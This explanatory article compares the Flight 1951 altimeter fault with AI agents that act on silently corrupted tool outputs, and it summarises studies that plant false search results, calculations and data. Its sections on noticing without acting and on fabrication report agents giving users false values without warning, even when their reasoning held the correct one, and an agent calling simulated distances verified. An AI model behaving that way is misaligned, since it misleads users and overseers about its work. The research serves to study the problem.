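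An agent can also make another call, and Yang and colleagues found that agents often made more calls when the outputs were false. This helps only if the new answer comes from a source that does not share the fault. The autothrottle kept receiving new heights from the left altimeter, but during the final descent every one was -8 feet. If the stock agent repeats its call, the same cache returns the same 12, so it has to check another source, such as the delivery records.

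If an AI agent gets a second reading that contradicts the first, both figures remain in its context. The model can therefore notice the contradiction, which is an advantage over a system that uses only the latest reading. But it can also still use the wrong figure several steps later, even after receiving the correct one. By contrast, a correct height from the left altimeter would have ended the autothrottle's landing mode.

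An agent can explain what it is doing, while the autothrottle could display only a one-word label. A manager who read "ordering 400 boxes because the stock is down to 12" would spot the mistake. But the explanation helps only if it reaches someone before the order goes out and includes the agent's doubts. Yang and colleagues found that some agents questioned a false output in their written reasoning but still passed it on to the user, usually without a warning.

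Two other differences favour the autothrottle. One is that it is predictable. The Dutch investigators' bench tests could reveal the left altimeter's label only because the equipment responds to the same input in the same way. Agents often respond to the same input differently. When Kraishan compared pairs of runs of the same task, with the same model and no faults, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. If someone replayed the stock agent's evening, it might place the order in one run and search the delivery records in the next. Tests of agents therefore measure how often they succeed or fail, and a single successful run is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

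The other difference is that engineers had at least tried to work out how often the altimeter failed. But the Dutch Safety Board found that the calculation made for certification was wrong, because it left out how the altimeter's computer, antennas and cables might affect one another. The developer of an agent's tool decides when the tool reports an error, and often nobody has measured how many false outputs it returns without reporting one.

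### Acting on a corrupted observation

The shared weakness can be stated exactly. Let s be the true state of the world, o the observation that a system receives, and a its action. The system's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action. If the policy sees only the observation, then

a ~ π(· | o)

s′ ~ p(· | s, a)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from", and s′ is the next state. The agent chooses its action based on the observation, but the result depends on the true state. On Flight 1951 the autothrottle set idle thrust based on a height reading of -8 feet, but the aircraft responded as it would at idle thrust at its true height of 1,950 feet.

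If two situations produce the same observation, a system that has only that observation must treat them alike. No rule based only on "-8 feet, normal" can keep the thrust on in the air and cut it on the runway. To tell the two cases apart, a system needs more information, such as a reading from a second instrument or its own earlier readings.

This formulation comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). The paper starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and each step earns a reward. It adds an imaginary adversary that replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), before the policy sees it. The adversary must choose ν(s) from a set B(s) of allowed observations. The paper's example is a car that plans its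 route from slightly wrong GPS coordinates and drives into a wall.

The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect. Against the most harmful adversary, it is

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here R is the reward for one step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. For every true state, the formula uses the allowed observation that leads to the worst result.

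Zhang and colleagues proved that the best policy for accurate observations can be a poor one when an adversary alters the observations. In an example with three states, an adversary that makes the agent mistake one state for another reduces that policy's reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward. In some cases, no policy based only on the current observation is best in every state.

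They also proved that the loss an attack can cause is at most a constant times the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities in a true state and in a false state the adversary may substitute. They used this result to train policies whose actions change little when the observation changes a little, and these policies withstood attacks better in video games and simulated control tasks. The result offers little protection for an autothrottle, which has to switch from holding speed to cutting thrust at some height. Its probability of cutting thrust is 0 at a reading of 1,950 feet and 1 at -8 feet, the largest difference possible.

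The accident fits two of the model's assumptions poorly. First, the set B(s) usually contains states close to the true one, such as GPS positions a few metres off, but -8 feet is far from 1,950. Second, the adversary's choice depends only on the current state, but the left altimeter apparently switched between -8 and 8,191 feet while the aircraft was level at 2,000 feet. The model can allow for this only if the state also includes whatever was wrong inside the altimeter system.

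Researchers who study agents often use a related model, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues apply it to tool use in *AgentRobustBench* (2026). The hidden state in their model includes what the user wants, how each tool works and whether each service is running properly. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes an agent in a company's digital workspace, where the state may include millions of files, settings and logs, far too many to fit in a context. In both papers the policy is π(a | h), where h is the history of observations and actions. This suits an agent because its context is such a history.

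Zhou and colleagues report that disturbed observations lowered accuracy by less than 5 percent. The disturbances were typing errors and rewordings in requests and tool descriptions, so this result is not evidence that agents withstand false readings.

Zhang and colleagues rejected the partially observable model for their purpose because fixed probabilities cannot represent a worst case. Which model fits better depends on the danger. An altimeter fault is not deliberate, so a probability describes it well, but someone who plants false search results to mislead an agent is closer to a worst-case adversary.

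Later work has extended both models. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training the agent and training the adversary. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) calculates how much the observation probabilities can change before a fixed policy loses more than an acceptable amount of value. A designer could use that figure to decide how reliable a sensor has to be.

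*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) adds a memory. Its agent keeps a set M of all the true states that are still possible. After each observation it removes the states that are too far from what it observed, and after each action it works out where the remaining ones could lead:

M′ₜ = Mₜ ∩ B(oₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = every state that action aₜ can reach from M′ₜ

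Suppose an autothrottle with this memory has stored the aircraft's height, 2,000 feet, and the most that height can change in a second, 100 feet. One second later, the height must be between 1,900 and 2,100 feet. If the altimeter can be wrong by up to 20 feet, a reading of -8 feet means the height is between -28 and 12 feet. The two ranges do not overlap, so the system detects the fault without a second altimeter.

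When no state is left, the published method falls back on the latest observation and takes the action that seems best for it. This never happened in the researchers' logged run, but on Flight 1951 it would have meant cutting the thrust. The method assumes that errors are small, but an empty set is a sign of a large error. It would be safer to keep the previous mode and raise an alarm.

### How believable was -8 feet?

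With probabilities, one can also calculate how much to believe a reading. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an aircraft on approach and still miles from the runway is at ground level in one case out of a million. Suppose also that the altimeter falsely indicates ground level in 2.9 cases out of 100,000, borrowing the hourly error rate derived earlier from Boeing's estimate. Finally, suppose that an altimeter at ground level always gives a reading like -8 feet, which is generous, since normal readings stop at -6. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

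P(ground level | -8 feet) = 0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.999999 × 0.000029) ≈ 0.033

or about 3 percent. In a million such cases, one aircraft really is at ground level and 29 have a false reading, so the reading is true once in 30.

The result depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that the aircraft is at ground level |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.3% |
| False heights last six minutes on average, so fewer are present at any moment | 26% |
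| One false height every 23 hours, as on the accident aircraft | 0.002% |
| The aircraft is over the runway, and ground level is as likely as not | 99.997% |

The last row explains why the autothrottle's rule worked on almost every flight. A reading near zero is excellent evidence of landing when the plane is over a runway, but the same reading is much more likely to be false when the plane is miles away. The rule did not include the distance to the runway.

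If the two altimeters are equally reliable and fail independently, adding the right altimeter's reading of 1,950 feet returns the chance of being at ground level to the original one in a million. A false low reading in the air is then as likely as a false high reading on the ground, so the two readings cancel out. The original figure is based on knowing that the aircraft is miles from the runway. An agent that finds a count of 12 boxes in one source and 412 in another also needs outside knowledge to choose between them, such as that one figure is from noon and the other includes the afternoon's delivery.

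### When it is right to trust the tool

Suppose an agent would answer a certain kind of question correctly 90 percent of the time without help, and a tool is right 95 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the possible ways for them to disagree are:

- The tool is right and the agent is wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095
- The agent is right and the tool is wrong: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045
- Both are wrong, with different answers: at most 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

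When the agent and the tool disagree, the tool is about twice as likely to be right (0.095 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 2.1). An agent with no other information should therefore accept the tool's answer, even though it will sometimes give up a correct answer of its own.

This conclusion is stronger if some errors have a common cause. If the agent and the tool give the same wrong answer 3 percent of the time, perhaps because both rely on the same mistaken website, the odds in favour of the tool when they disagree rise to (0.10 − 0.03) ÷ (0.05 − 0.03) = 3.5 to one. But their agreement is then weaker evidence that the answer is right, because they are wrong together six times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

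Average reliability can be a poor guide to a particular question. If the agent is 99 percent reliable on simple arithmetic and the tool is still right 95 percent of the time, the odds are about five to one in the agent's favour when they disagree. To judge when to defer, an agent needs a realistic idea of how reliable it and the tool are on each question.

Yang and colleagues measure how often a false tool output replaces an answer that the agent gets right without the tool. Some of these replacements may be reasonable, because the agent does not know which of its answers are right. A replacement is harder to defend when the question is easy or the output is absurd.

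The odds also leave out the cost of a mistake. Suppose 5 percent of the low counts the stock agent receives are false, and each unwanted order costs the shop $4,000. An agent that trusts every low count will be right 19 times out of 20, but its mistakes will cost an average of 0.05 × $4,000 = $200 per order. If searching the delivery records costs a few cents and catches most of the false counts, the agent should do so before ordering.

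## How often do AI agents pass on a wrong tool output?

When Yang and colleagues planted plausible errors in the outputs of three tools, AI agents passed on 68.0 percent of the errors from web search, 40.1 percent of those from another language model and 35.5 percent of those from a program. In many cases the agents gave up a correct answer of their own. But the web search agents usually had no untampered second source except their own knowledge, so the 68.0 percent figure is closer to a failure of both altimeters than to Flight 1951, where one altimeter still worked. In other experiments, agents could reach a correct source and still often gave the wrong answer.

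### How the researchers planted the errors

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models, mostly smaller or cheaper ones, from the Qwen, Gemini, Gemma, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families. Each model worked with three tools:

| Tool | Task | Planted error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | Search results that give a wrong answer | A former German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, named as the current one |
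| Sub-agent, a second model that reports on a document | Summaries of 45 papers and novels | A false claim in place of a main claim | A paper on "attention", a technique in language models, said to use a different technique |
| Code executor, which runs programs the agent writes | 300 arithmetic problems | Wrong numbers in the program's output | 8.456 instead of 7.047 |

For the arithmetic problems, the researchers changed every number o that the program printed into

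o′ = s × o × r or o′ = s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100

Here s is 1 or -1, and p is between 1 and 100 for the plausible errors. One problem asks for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. If p is 20, the agent receives 8.456, 5.872, or the negative of one of these.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contains the planted error, counting only runs in which the error reached the agent. An agent that cannot answer a question without the tool has little basis for rejecting the tool's output, so the researchers also calculated an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

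One question was which animal first orbited the Earth. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika, the dog that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. The planted answer was Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but did not go into orbit. Whenever an agent searched, another language model rewrote the relevant results to support the planted answer, and the researchers' software dropped any result that still contained the correct one. Several models then answered "Albert II". Each of these answers raised both rates, because the model had answered correctly without searching.

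### Results for the three tools

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate | Range of adoption rates across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 41.1% to 83.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 22.5% to 61.4% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 4.9% to 60.4% |

A language model graded the search answers and the summaries. It agreed with human graders about whether the agent had adopted the wrong tool output in 98.5 percent of the search answers they checked and 94.4 percent of the summaries, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the results.

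Models that resisted one tool's errors did not necessarily resist another's. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9 percent of the false calculations but 67.7 percent of the false search results. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6 percent of the arithmetic problems on its own, yet adopted the false output on 60.2 percent of those it could solve.

The arithmetic figures may partly reflect the instructions, which told the agents to use the tool to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues also gave six models the same false numbers without a tool call. On average, the models adopted the false number 40.2 percent of the time when it came from the tool, 1.8 percent when it came from the user, and 3.8 percent when it appeared as background text. However, the models had no tool to call in the last two conditions, so the source of the number may not explain the whole difference. For web search, the adoption rate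 did not fall when the same false information came from the user or appeared as background text.

### Which errors get through

Yang and colleagues planted three kinds of false answer in the search results, and the adoption rates differed widely:

| Planted answer | Example for the German chancellor | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once correct, or easily confused with the correct answer | Olaf Scholz | 68.0% | 56.4% |
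| Invented name or extreme number | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Correct answer to an unrelated question | 11 | 12.6% | 6.6% |

Agents passed on an invented name more often than a real but unrelated answer, probably because the name was at least the right kind of answer. A chancellor could be called "Teslan Fengrave" but not "11". The false height on Flight 1951 was only two feet from a normal reading on the ground, so it resembles the first row of the table.

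Agents also adopted more errors about facts that change often. The adoption rate was 59.7 percent for facts that never change, 66.1 percent for slow-changing facts and 76.6 percent for fast-changing ones. This is partly sensible because a model's knowledge of recent events may be out of date. But the override rate was almost the same for all three groups, between 53.6 and 56.1 percent, so models gave up correct answers even about facts that could not have changed, as with Laika.

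In arithmetic, the sign mattered most. Agents adopted 56.3 percent of the errors that kept the correct sign but only 14.7 percent of those that reversed it. An agent can often check a sign without doing the calculation. In the example above, both numbers are greater than 1, so the logarithm cannot be negative. Agents also adopted far fewer errors in addition (13.0 percent) than in logarithms (57.1 percent), which are harder to check mentally. Even when the result was between about 2 and 101 times too large or too small, agents adopted 24.5 percent of the errors.

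### Errors in longer tasks

Yang and colleagues then gave six models 54 problems that required two tools. The agent had to find a literary fact, look up the matching number in a table and use it in a calculation. With correct outputs, the agents solved more than 98 percent of the problems. When both tools gave false outputs, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent with web search and a code executor, and to 26.2 percent with a sub-agent and a code executor.

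To solve a problem, an agent had to resist both errors. In the web search version, the agents adopted 62.6 percent of the false facts and 52.7 percent of the false calculations. If resisting one error had no effect on resisting the other, the expected accuracy would be

(1 − 0.626) × (1 − 0.527) ≈ 0.18

or 18 percent. The same calculation gives 23 percent for the sub-agent version. Both figures are slightly below the measured accuracy, partly because some runs did not receive both errors. The agents' failures on the chain are therefore about what their failures on each tool would predict.

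Results on other tasks varied widely. On mathematical word problems, seven models adopted 21.5 percent of the false calculations. On multiple-choice questions about long texts, seven models adopted 94.7 percent of the false claims in a sub-agent's report, with an override rate of 91.9 percent. The second result is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it seems, because the agent could not read the text. Each question also had four options, so a model guessing at random would pass the two-out-of-three test for knowing the answer about 16 percent of the time.

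### Do stronger models resist better?

Larger models generally adopted fewer errors, but not with every tool. To test stronger models, Yang and colleagues gave four of them 90 of the web search questions with plausible errors:

| Model | Correct without search | Adoption rate | Override rate | 95% interval for the override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% | 23.5% to 50.0% |
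| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% | 13.6% to 54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% | 25.6% to 54.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% | 23.8% to 46.8% |

These rates are lower than the averages for the 14 other models, so stronger models probably adopt wrong outputs less often. But the intervals are too wide to rank the four, and strength is not the only factor. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the original 14, had an adoption rate of 41.1 percent on the full set of questions, lower than the rate for any of the four on their smaller set.

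The study did not include the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Their rates could be lower, but the existing results do not show by how much.

### What if a correct source is available?

In the web search task, every result that contained an answer supported the same false one, and another search returned more results supporting that answer. On Flight 1951, only one of the two altimeters read -8 feet. The task was more like the crash of Flight 888T, where two frozen sensors gave matching readings.

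The agent could check the search results only against its own knowledge, which was right about 55 percent of the time. If a real search engine is right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent of the agent's, then when the two disagree, the search engine is about seven times as likely to be right. Believing the search results was therefore often reasonable, even though it failed in this test. The 68.0 percent doesn't estimate how often an agent would ignore a working second altimeter.

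The arithmetic task is a closer comparison because the models could solve most of the problems themselves. Some models use this ability to correct a tool. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes cases in which a calculator returned a false value, such as 29 instead of 30, and the model continued with the correct value without mentioning the error.

A better test leaves a correct source in place and checks whether agents use it. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 167 test cases from online shopping. Each agent took over a partly completed task in which one earlier step contained a false value. For example, a tool might have recorded a user's main interest as "blockchain" when the user mostly watched local football. If the agent called the tool again, the new result no longer contained the planted error.

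False values cut success roughly in half. Across ten models, agents completed 72 to 83 percent of the tasks when the recorded value was correct, but only 28 to 40 percent when it was false. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 76.5 to 40.3 percent and GPT-5.5 from 71.6 to 36.3 percent. The agents could have called the tool again for a second reading, but they did so in only 147 of a possible 1,670 runs with a false value. However, they had inherited that value from someone else's work, and might have been more careful with a result they had requested themselves.

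Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested agents that analyse data. Their software changed a tool's output but left the original data table intact. For instance, the tool might name the wrong store as the one with the highest revenue, while the table still listed the right one. On 118 tasks with a GPT model, the false outputs lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran the agent.

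Tao and Yin also had agents retry 24 tasks that agents had answered wrongly because of false data. The agents retried each task twice with correct data and twice with data that were still false. All 48 attempts with correct data succeeded, and all 48 with false data failed. Because the researchers arranged these retries, the experiment shows that a correct second source can fix a wrong answer, but not that an agent will consult one unprompted.

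A tool output can also be wrong because it is incomplete. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran agents on real files and databases, with another route to the answer available in every task. When a tool returned only part of the data in a form that looked complete, 38.3 percent of the runs ended in a confident wrong answer. One agent received half the rows and reported a total revenue of $32,000, but the correct total was $48,750. The four models tested were older or smaller, but even DeepSeek-V4, which did best overall, gave a confident wrong answer in 27.2 percent of these runs.

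In all three experiments, the agent had to find the second source. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested what happens when an agent's own tool calls reveal a contradiction. Each task had two versions. In one, the sources agreed, and the agent was supposed to finish the task. In the other, they conflicted, for example when a file was labelled 2024 but the official register listed 2025, and the agent was supposed to stop or ask the user.

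On average, seventeen models handled both versions correctly in only 28 percent of the pairs, the worst result among eight kinds of problem. Deciding at random could score at most 25 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 40.0 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 30.0 percent. The scoring was strict, since an agent that worked out which source was right and carried on would have failed. But most of the errors came from agents that continued when they should have stopped. When the altimeters disagree, the 737's comparator also does nothing more than stop.

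### From a broken calculator to real faults

Earlier models also trusted faulty tools. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 300 simple equations, each with a false result from a calculator. The researchers changed a digit in the correct answer, made it much larger or smaller, or reversed its sign. In the simplest version of the test, accuracy ranged from 16 percent for Command-R to 84 percent for Gemini 1.5. Models often copied the false result and invented a justification for it, and some did far worse than they had without a calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped most of the models.

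In Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 accepted results with reversed signs less often than results with other errors, as did the newer models in Yang and colleagues' study. But Sun and colleagues printed the calculator's result in the question instead of letting the model call the tool. When Yang and colleagues presented false results in a similar way, newer models rarely adopted them. This suggests that models have become better at questioning numbers someone gives them but still trust numbers they get from a tool. The two studies used different problems and instructions, so the comparison is rough.

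All these experiments used errors that researchers had designed. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a test closer to real use, with faults copied from incidents in working software systems, though the agents still ran in a test environment. In roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace false values, those values spread to later steps. About two thirds of those one in five still passed the check for completing the task, so a company that used only that check would count them as successes.

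## Do AI agents notice a tool failure that raises no error?

AI agents miss many tool failures that raise no error. In an experiment by Kraishan, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. The lower figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials in which nothing was wrong. Some agents question a false tool output and work out the correct value, but still give the user the false one.

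### Announced and silent failures in the same tasks

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use. In each task, a user makes several requests in turn to an agent working in a simulated system, such as a file store, a travel booking service or the controls of a car. Software between the agent and its tools introduced at most one fault per trial.

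| Fault | What the agent receives | Trials in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error message | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | An error message | 91.2% |
| Renamed input | An error message | 91.2% |
| Silent corruption | A wrong value in the normal format | 58.8% |
| None | The correct value | 26.8% |

Silent corruption changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list, or replaced part of a record. It happened only once per trial, so an agent that called the tool again would get the correct value.

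The three faults that raise an error need different responses. An agent can retry after a timeout, but it has to find another tool if one is missing and rewrite its call if an input has a new name. Agents noticed all three about equally often, so they seem to respond to the error message itself. To recognise a false value without such a message, an agent has to compare it with something else. For example, it might notice that a car's fuel level is higher than its tank can hold.

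Some of the remarks about silent corruption probably had nothing to do with the false value. If agents would have reported a problem in 26.8 percent of those trials anyway, the share of the remaining trials in which the false value prompted them to do so is

(0.588 − 0.268) ÷ (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44

or 44 percent. The same calculation gives 88 percent for announced failures. By this estimate, agents noticed fewer than half of the silent failures.

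The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks. The 95 percent interval for silent corruption runs from 45.7 to 71.2 percent, which is still well below the interval for announced failures. The six models, from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, are far behind the strongest models of December 2026, and the tasks were simulations.

Detection was also hard to measure. Another language model labelled whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem. It received the tool's output and the agent's next words, but not whether there had been a fault. Its labels matched Kraishan's in 85.9 percent of the trials that both had labelled. An agent that noticed a fault but did not mention it counted as having missed it.

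### What a missed failure costs

Silent corruption barely changed how the tasks ended. With it, 60.4 percent of trials left the simulated system in the same state as a fault-free run of the same task by the same model. Two fault-free runs agreed 63.3 percent of the time. Only a missing tool clearly reduced agreement, to 39.9 percent.

This is less reassuring because Kraishan checked the state of the system, not what the agent told the user. If an agent reads a false bank balance and gives it to the user, the trial counts as a success because the account hasn't changed, even though the user has the wrong figure. The trial would fail if the agent used the false balance to transfer the wrong amount, as the autothrottle used the false height to set the thrust.

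Faults did much more damage in a second experiment, where agents had to deal with them to succeed. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a test of 400 tasks, most of which need five to eleven tool calls. An agent might look up a share price, convert it to another currency and email the result. The researchers added faults with and without error messages. The silent faults included physically impossible values, contradictions and missing information, all in the normal format.

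Some faults affected only the first call, so a retry would fix them. Others were permanent, so the agent had to find another route or, if there was none, stop and say so. These are the average recovery rates for nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | With an error message | Without an error message |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent fault | 38.1% | 17.6% |

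The agents had these low rates even though their instructions warned them that tools could fail. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0 percent of the tasks when the tools worked, but only about 6 percent when a tool had a silent fault. *Outcome Monitors* reports a similar result for four DeepSeek and Qwen models, which completed 10.9 percent of a set of harder ToolMaze tasks with silent faults.

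Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to agents trusting false outputs too much. That is plausible, since a single retry would have fixed a temporary fault and agents usually did retry when they saw an error message. But a recovery rate cannot show whether an agent missed the fault or noticed it and failed to respond. Kraishan measured noticing and recovery separately and found only a weak link between them. Agents that noticed a fault recovered somewhat more often than agents that missed the same kind of fault, but part of the difference came from some models being better at both.

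Larger models did not recover from faults much better. Among the six models in ToolMaze whose sizes are public, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in tasks completed with working tools, but only 4.9 points in recovery. Six models from different developers are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a more capable agent will not necessarily be good at handling faults.

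### Where the false answer begins

An agent that cannot get the data it needs can still fail safely by saying so. To find out how often agents do this, Kaynar and colleagues gave four models 30 tasks, introduced nine kinds of fault and compared each final answer with the correct one. A "confident fabrication" was an answer that stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and an "honest failure" was one that reported the problem or gave no result. The 2,100 runs with faults ended as follows:

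| Model | Confident fabrication | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but it fabricated an answer more than three times as often. A success rate alone would not show this difference, which matters to anyone who acts on the answers.

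The kind of fault mattered even more than the model. When the operating system refused access to a file, 78.1 percent of runs ended in an honest failure. With partial data, 38.3 percent ended in a fabrication. The 38.3 percent figure probably understates the danger, because the partial-data fault left the tool's output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. If all of the roughly 124 fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the rate in those runs was about 56 percent.

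Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the output caused the difference by changing only what the faulty tool call returned in the same tasks. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2 percent of runs with partial data, 19.8 percent with an empty result and 16.0 percent with a message that the data were unavailable. This is strong evidence that misleading data cause fabrications that agents would not make if told the data were unavailable.

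When a permanent fault produced a visible failure, agents that repeated the call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for those that repeated it once or not at all. When the data were incomplete or garbled, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 percent of runs. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the agent accepts the faulty data as soon as they arrive and builds its answer on them. They call this "silent ingestion".

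The number of repeated calls is weaker evidence of silent ingestion than the comparison of outputs. An agent that doubted the data might have looked elsewhere instead of repeating the call, which in this experiment would have returned faulty data again. Still, silent ingestion fits cases such as the false revenue total of $32,000.

### Does reasoning help?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which should give them a chance to check a strange result. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, the share of runs with fabrications rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Fabrications increased in all four models.

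Kraishan's results seem to suggest the opposite. The experiment paired three reasoning models, which deliberate at length before they respond, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally well. The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and for DeepSeek it was small enough to be due to chance.

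Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without written reasoning and looked at their final answers, while Kraishan compared different models and looked at what they said after the fault. Doubts that a reasoning model expressed only in its private reasoning may therefore not have counted in Kraishan's study. Yang and colleagues also looked at final answers and found that, with all three tools, the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible errors than the ordinary versions. On balance, reasoning appears to keep some false values out of answers, even if it does not make agents more likely to mention a fault.

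### Noticing without acting

An agent's written reasoning can show whether it doubted a false answer. Yang and colleagues looked at runs where an agent had adopted a plausible error from a search engine or an arithmetic program. They recorded whether the agent questioned the tool's output in its last piece of reasoning and whether that reasoning contained the correct value.

| Model | Arithmetic: questioned the output | Arithmetic: contained the correct value | Search: questioned the output | Search: contained the correct value |
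|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 87.9% | 73.0% | 49.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 96.0% | 64.2% | 59.3% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.1% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 13.8% | 0.4% | 9.4% | 5.8% |

Qwen3-30B-Think accepted a false calculation result in 355 runs. In 259 of them, its reasoning contained the correct number, but it gave the user the false one without a warning. For the logarithm problem described earlier, this would mean working out 7.047, seeing that the program had returned 8.456, and answering 8.456.

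The GPT figures are hard to compare with these because OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, which may leave out doubts. The researchers also examined two Gemini models, but had summaries for only a few of their arithmetic runs. Qwen's rate of questioning may be somewhat inflated because it includes remarks about rounding and formatting as well as real suspicion. Those remarks don't affect the share of runs that contained the correct value.

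These runs show that an agent can express doubt in its reasoning and still give a false answer without warning the user. All of them ended in a false answer, so they do not show how often doubt leads an agent to reject a false output. Across all 14 models, only 4.2 percent of the answers that repeated a false search result or calculation included a warning. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer-30B, and without it the rate was 1.5 percent. Muse included a warning in 53.3 percent of its answers that repeated a false search result, so a model can pass on an error and still tell the user that something may be wrong.

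Agents also fail to act on evidence in longer tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced how errors developed in agents' runs, including errors in the agents' own beliefs and actions. In 68 runs, evidence against the error was available before its effects appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19. In one run, an agent checking the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The study counts runs in which an error had visible effects, so it would miss cases where an agent corrected the error early.

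Checking a result with another tool can give false confidence if the check is too narrow. Liu and colleagues gave agents a location record that placed a pedestrian at two points about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes. Some agents called a verification tool that compared only the times, accepted its approval and reported full confidence in the record. Others explained the gap away by saying the person was probably in transit. Like the altimeter's "normal" label, the tool's approval was correct about what it covered but did not cover the error.

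### Can a model tell true outputs from false ones?

Yang and colleagues tested whether a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, differ after a true and a false tool output. They recorded the activations of three models just after the arithmetic tool returned its first result, before the model wrote anything further. Using only runs in which the model went on to accept the result, they trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from the activations whether the result was true or false.

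Given one run with a false output and one with a true output, a probe ranked the false one as more likely to be false 99.3 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The researchers tested each probe on problems that were not in its training data, so it could not have succeeded by memorising the answers.

These models therefore contain information that distinguishes true outputs from false ones, even when they accept the false ones. This does not mean the models know an output is false the way a person would, since a probe can pick up any consistent difference, and some of the false numbers had the wrong sign or were far too large or too small. The test also covered only arithmetic, which these models can mostly do without a tool. A false stock count would probably be harder to detect with a probe, because a model cannot check it against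 its training.

### How the masking compares with Flight 1951

Three things hid the altimeter fault on Flight 1951, and all three have counterparts in AI agents. First, the crew got no warning of the fault, just as an agent gets no error when a tool fails silently. Second, the effects looked normal at first because the crew wanted idle thrust. A manager who receives a wrong but plausible revenue total likewise has no reason to question it. Third, other systems kept working. The autopilot followed the glide slope accurately, and an agent with one false figure can still complete every other step and write a clear report.

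Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, found this kind of masking in a personal assistant in daily use. Over eight weeks, Wu, who built and runs the system, documented 22 incidents in which something failed but every automatic check passed. The system had more than 4,000 software tests, but a person reading its output discovered about 70 percent of the silent failures. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. These figures come from a single system and include only failures that someone eventually found.

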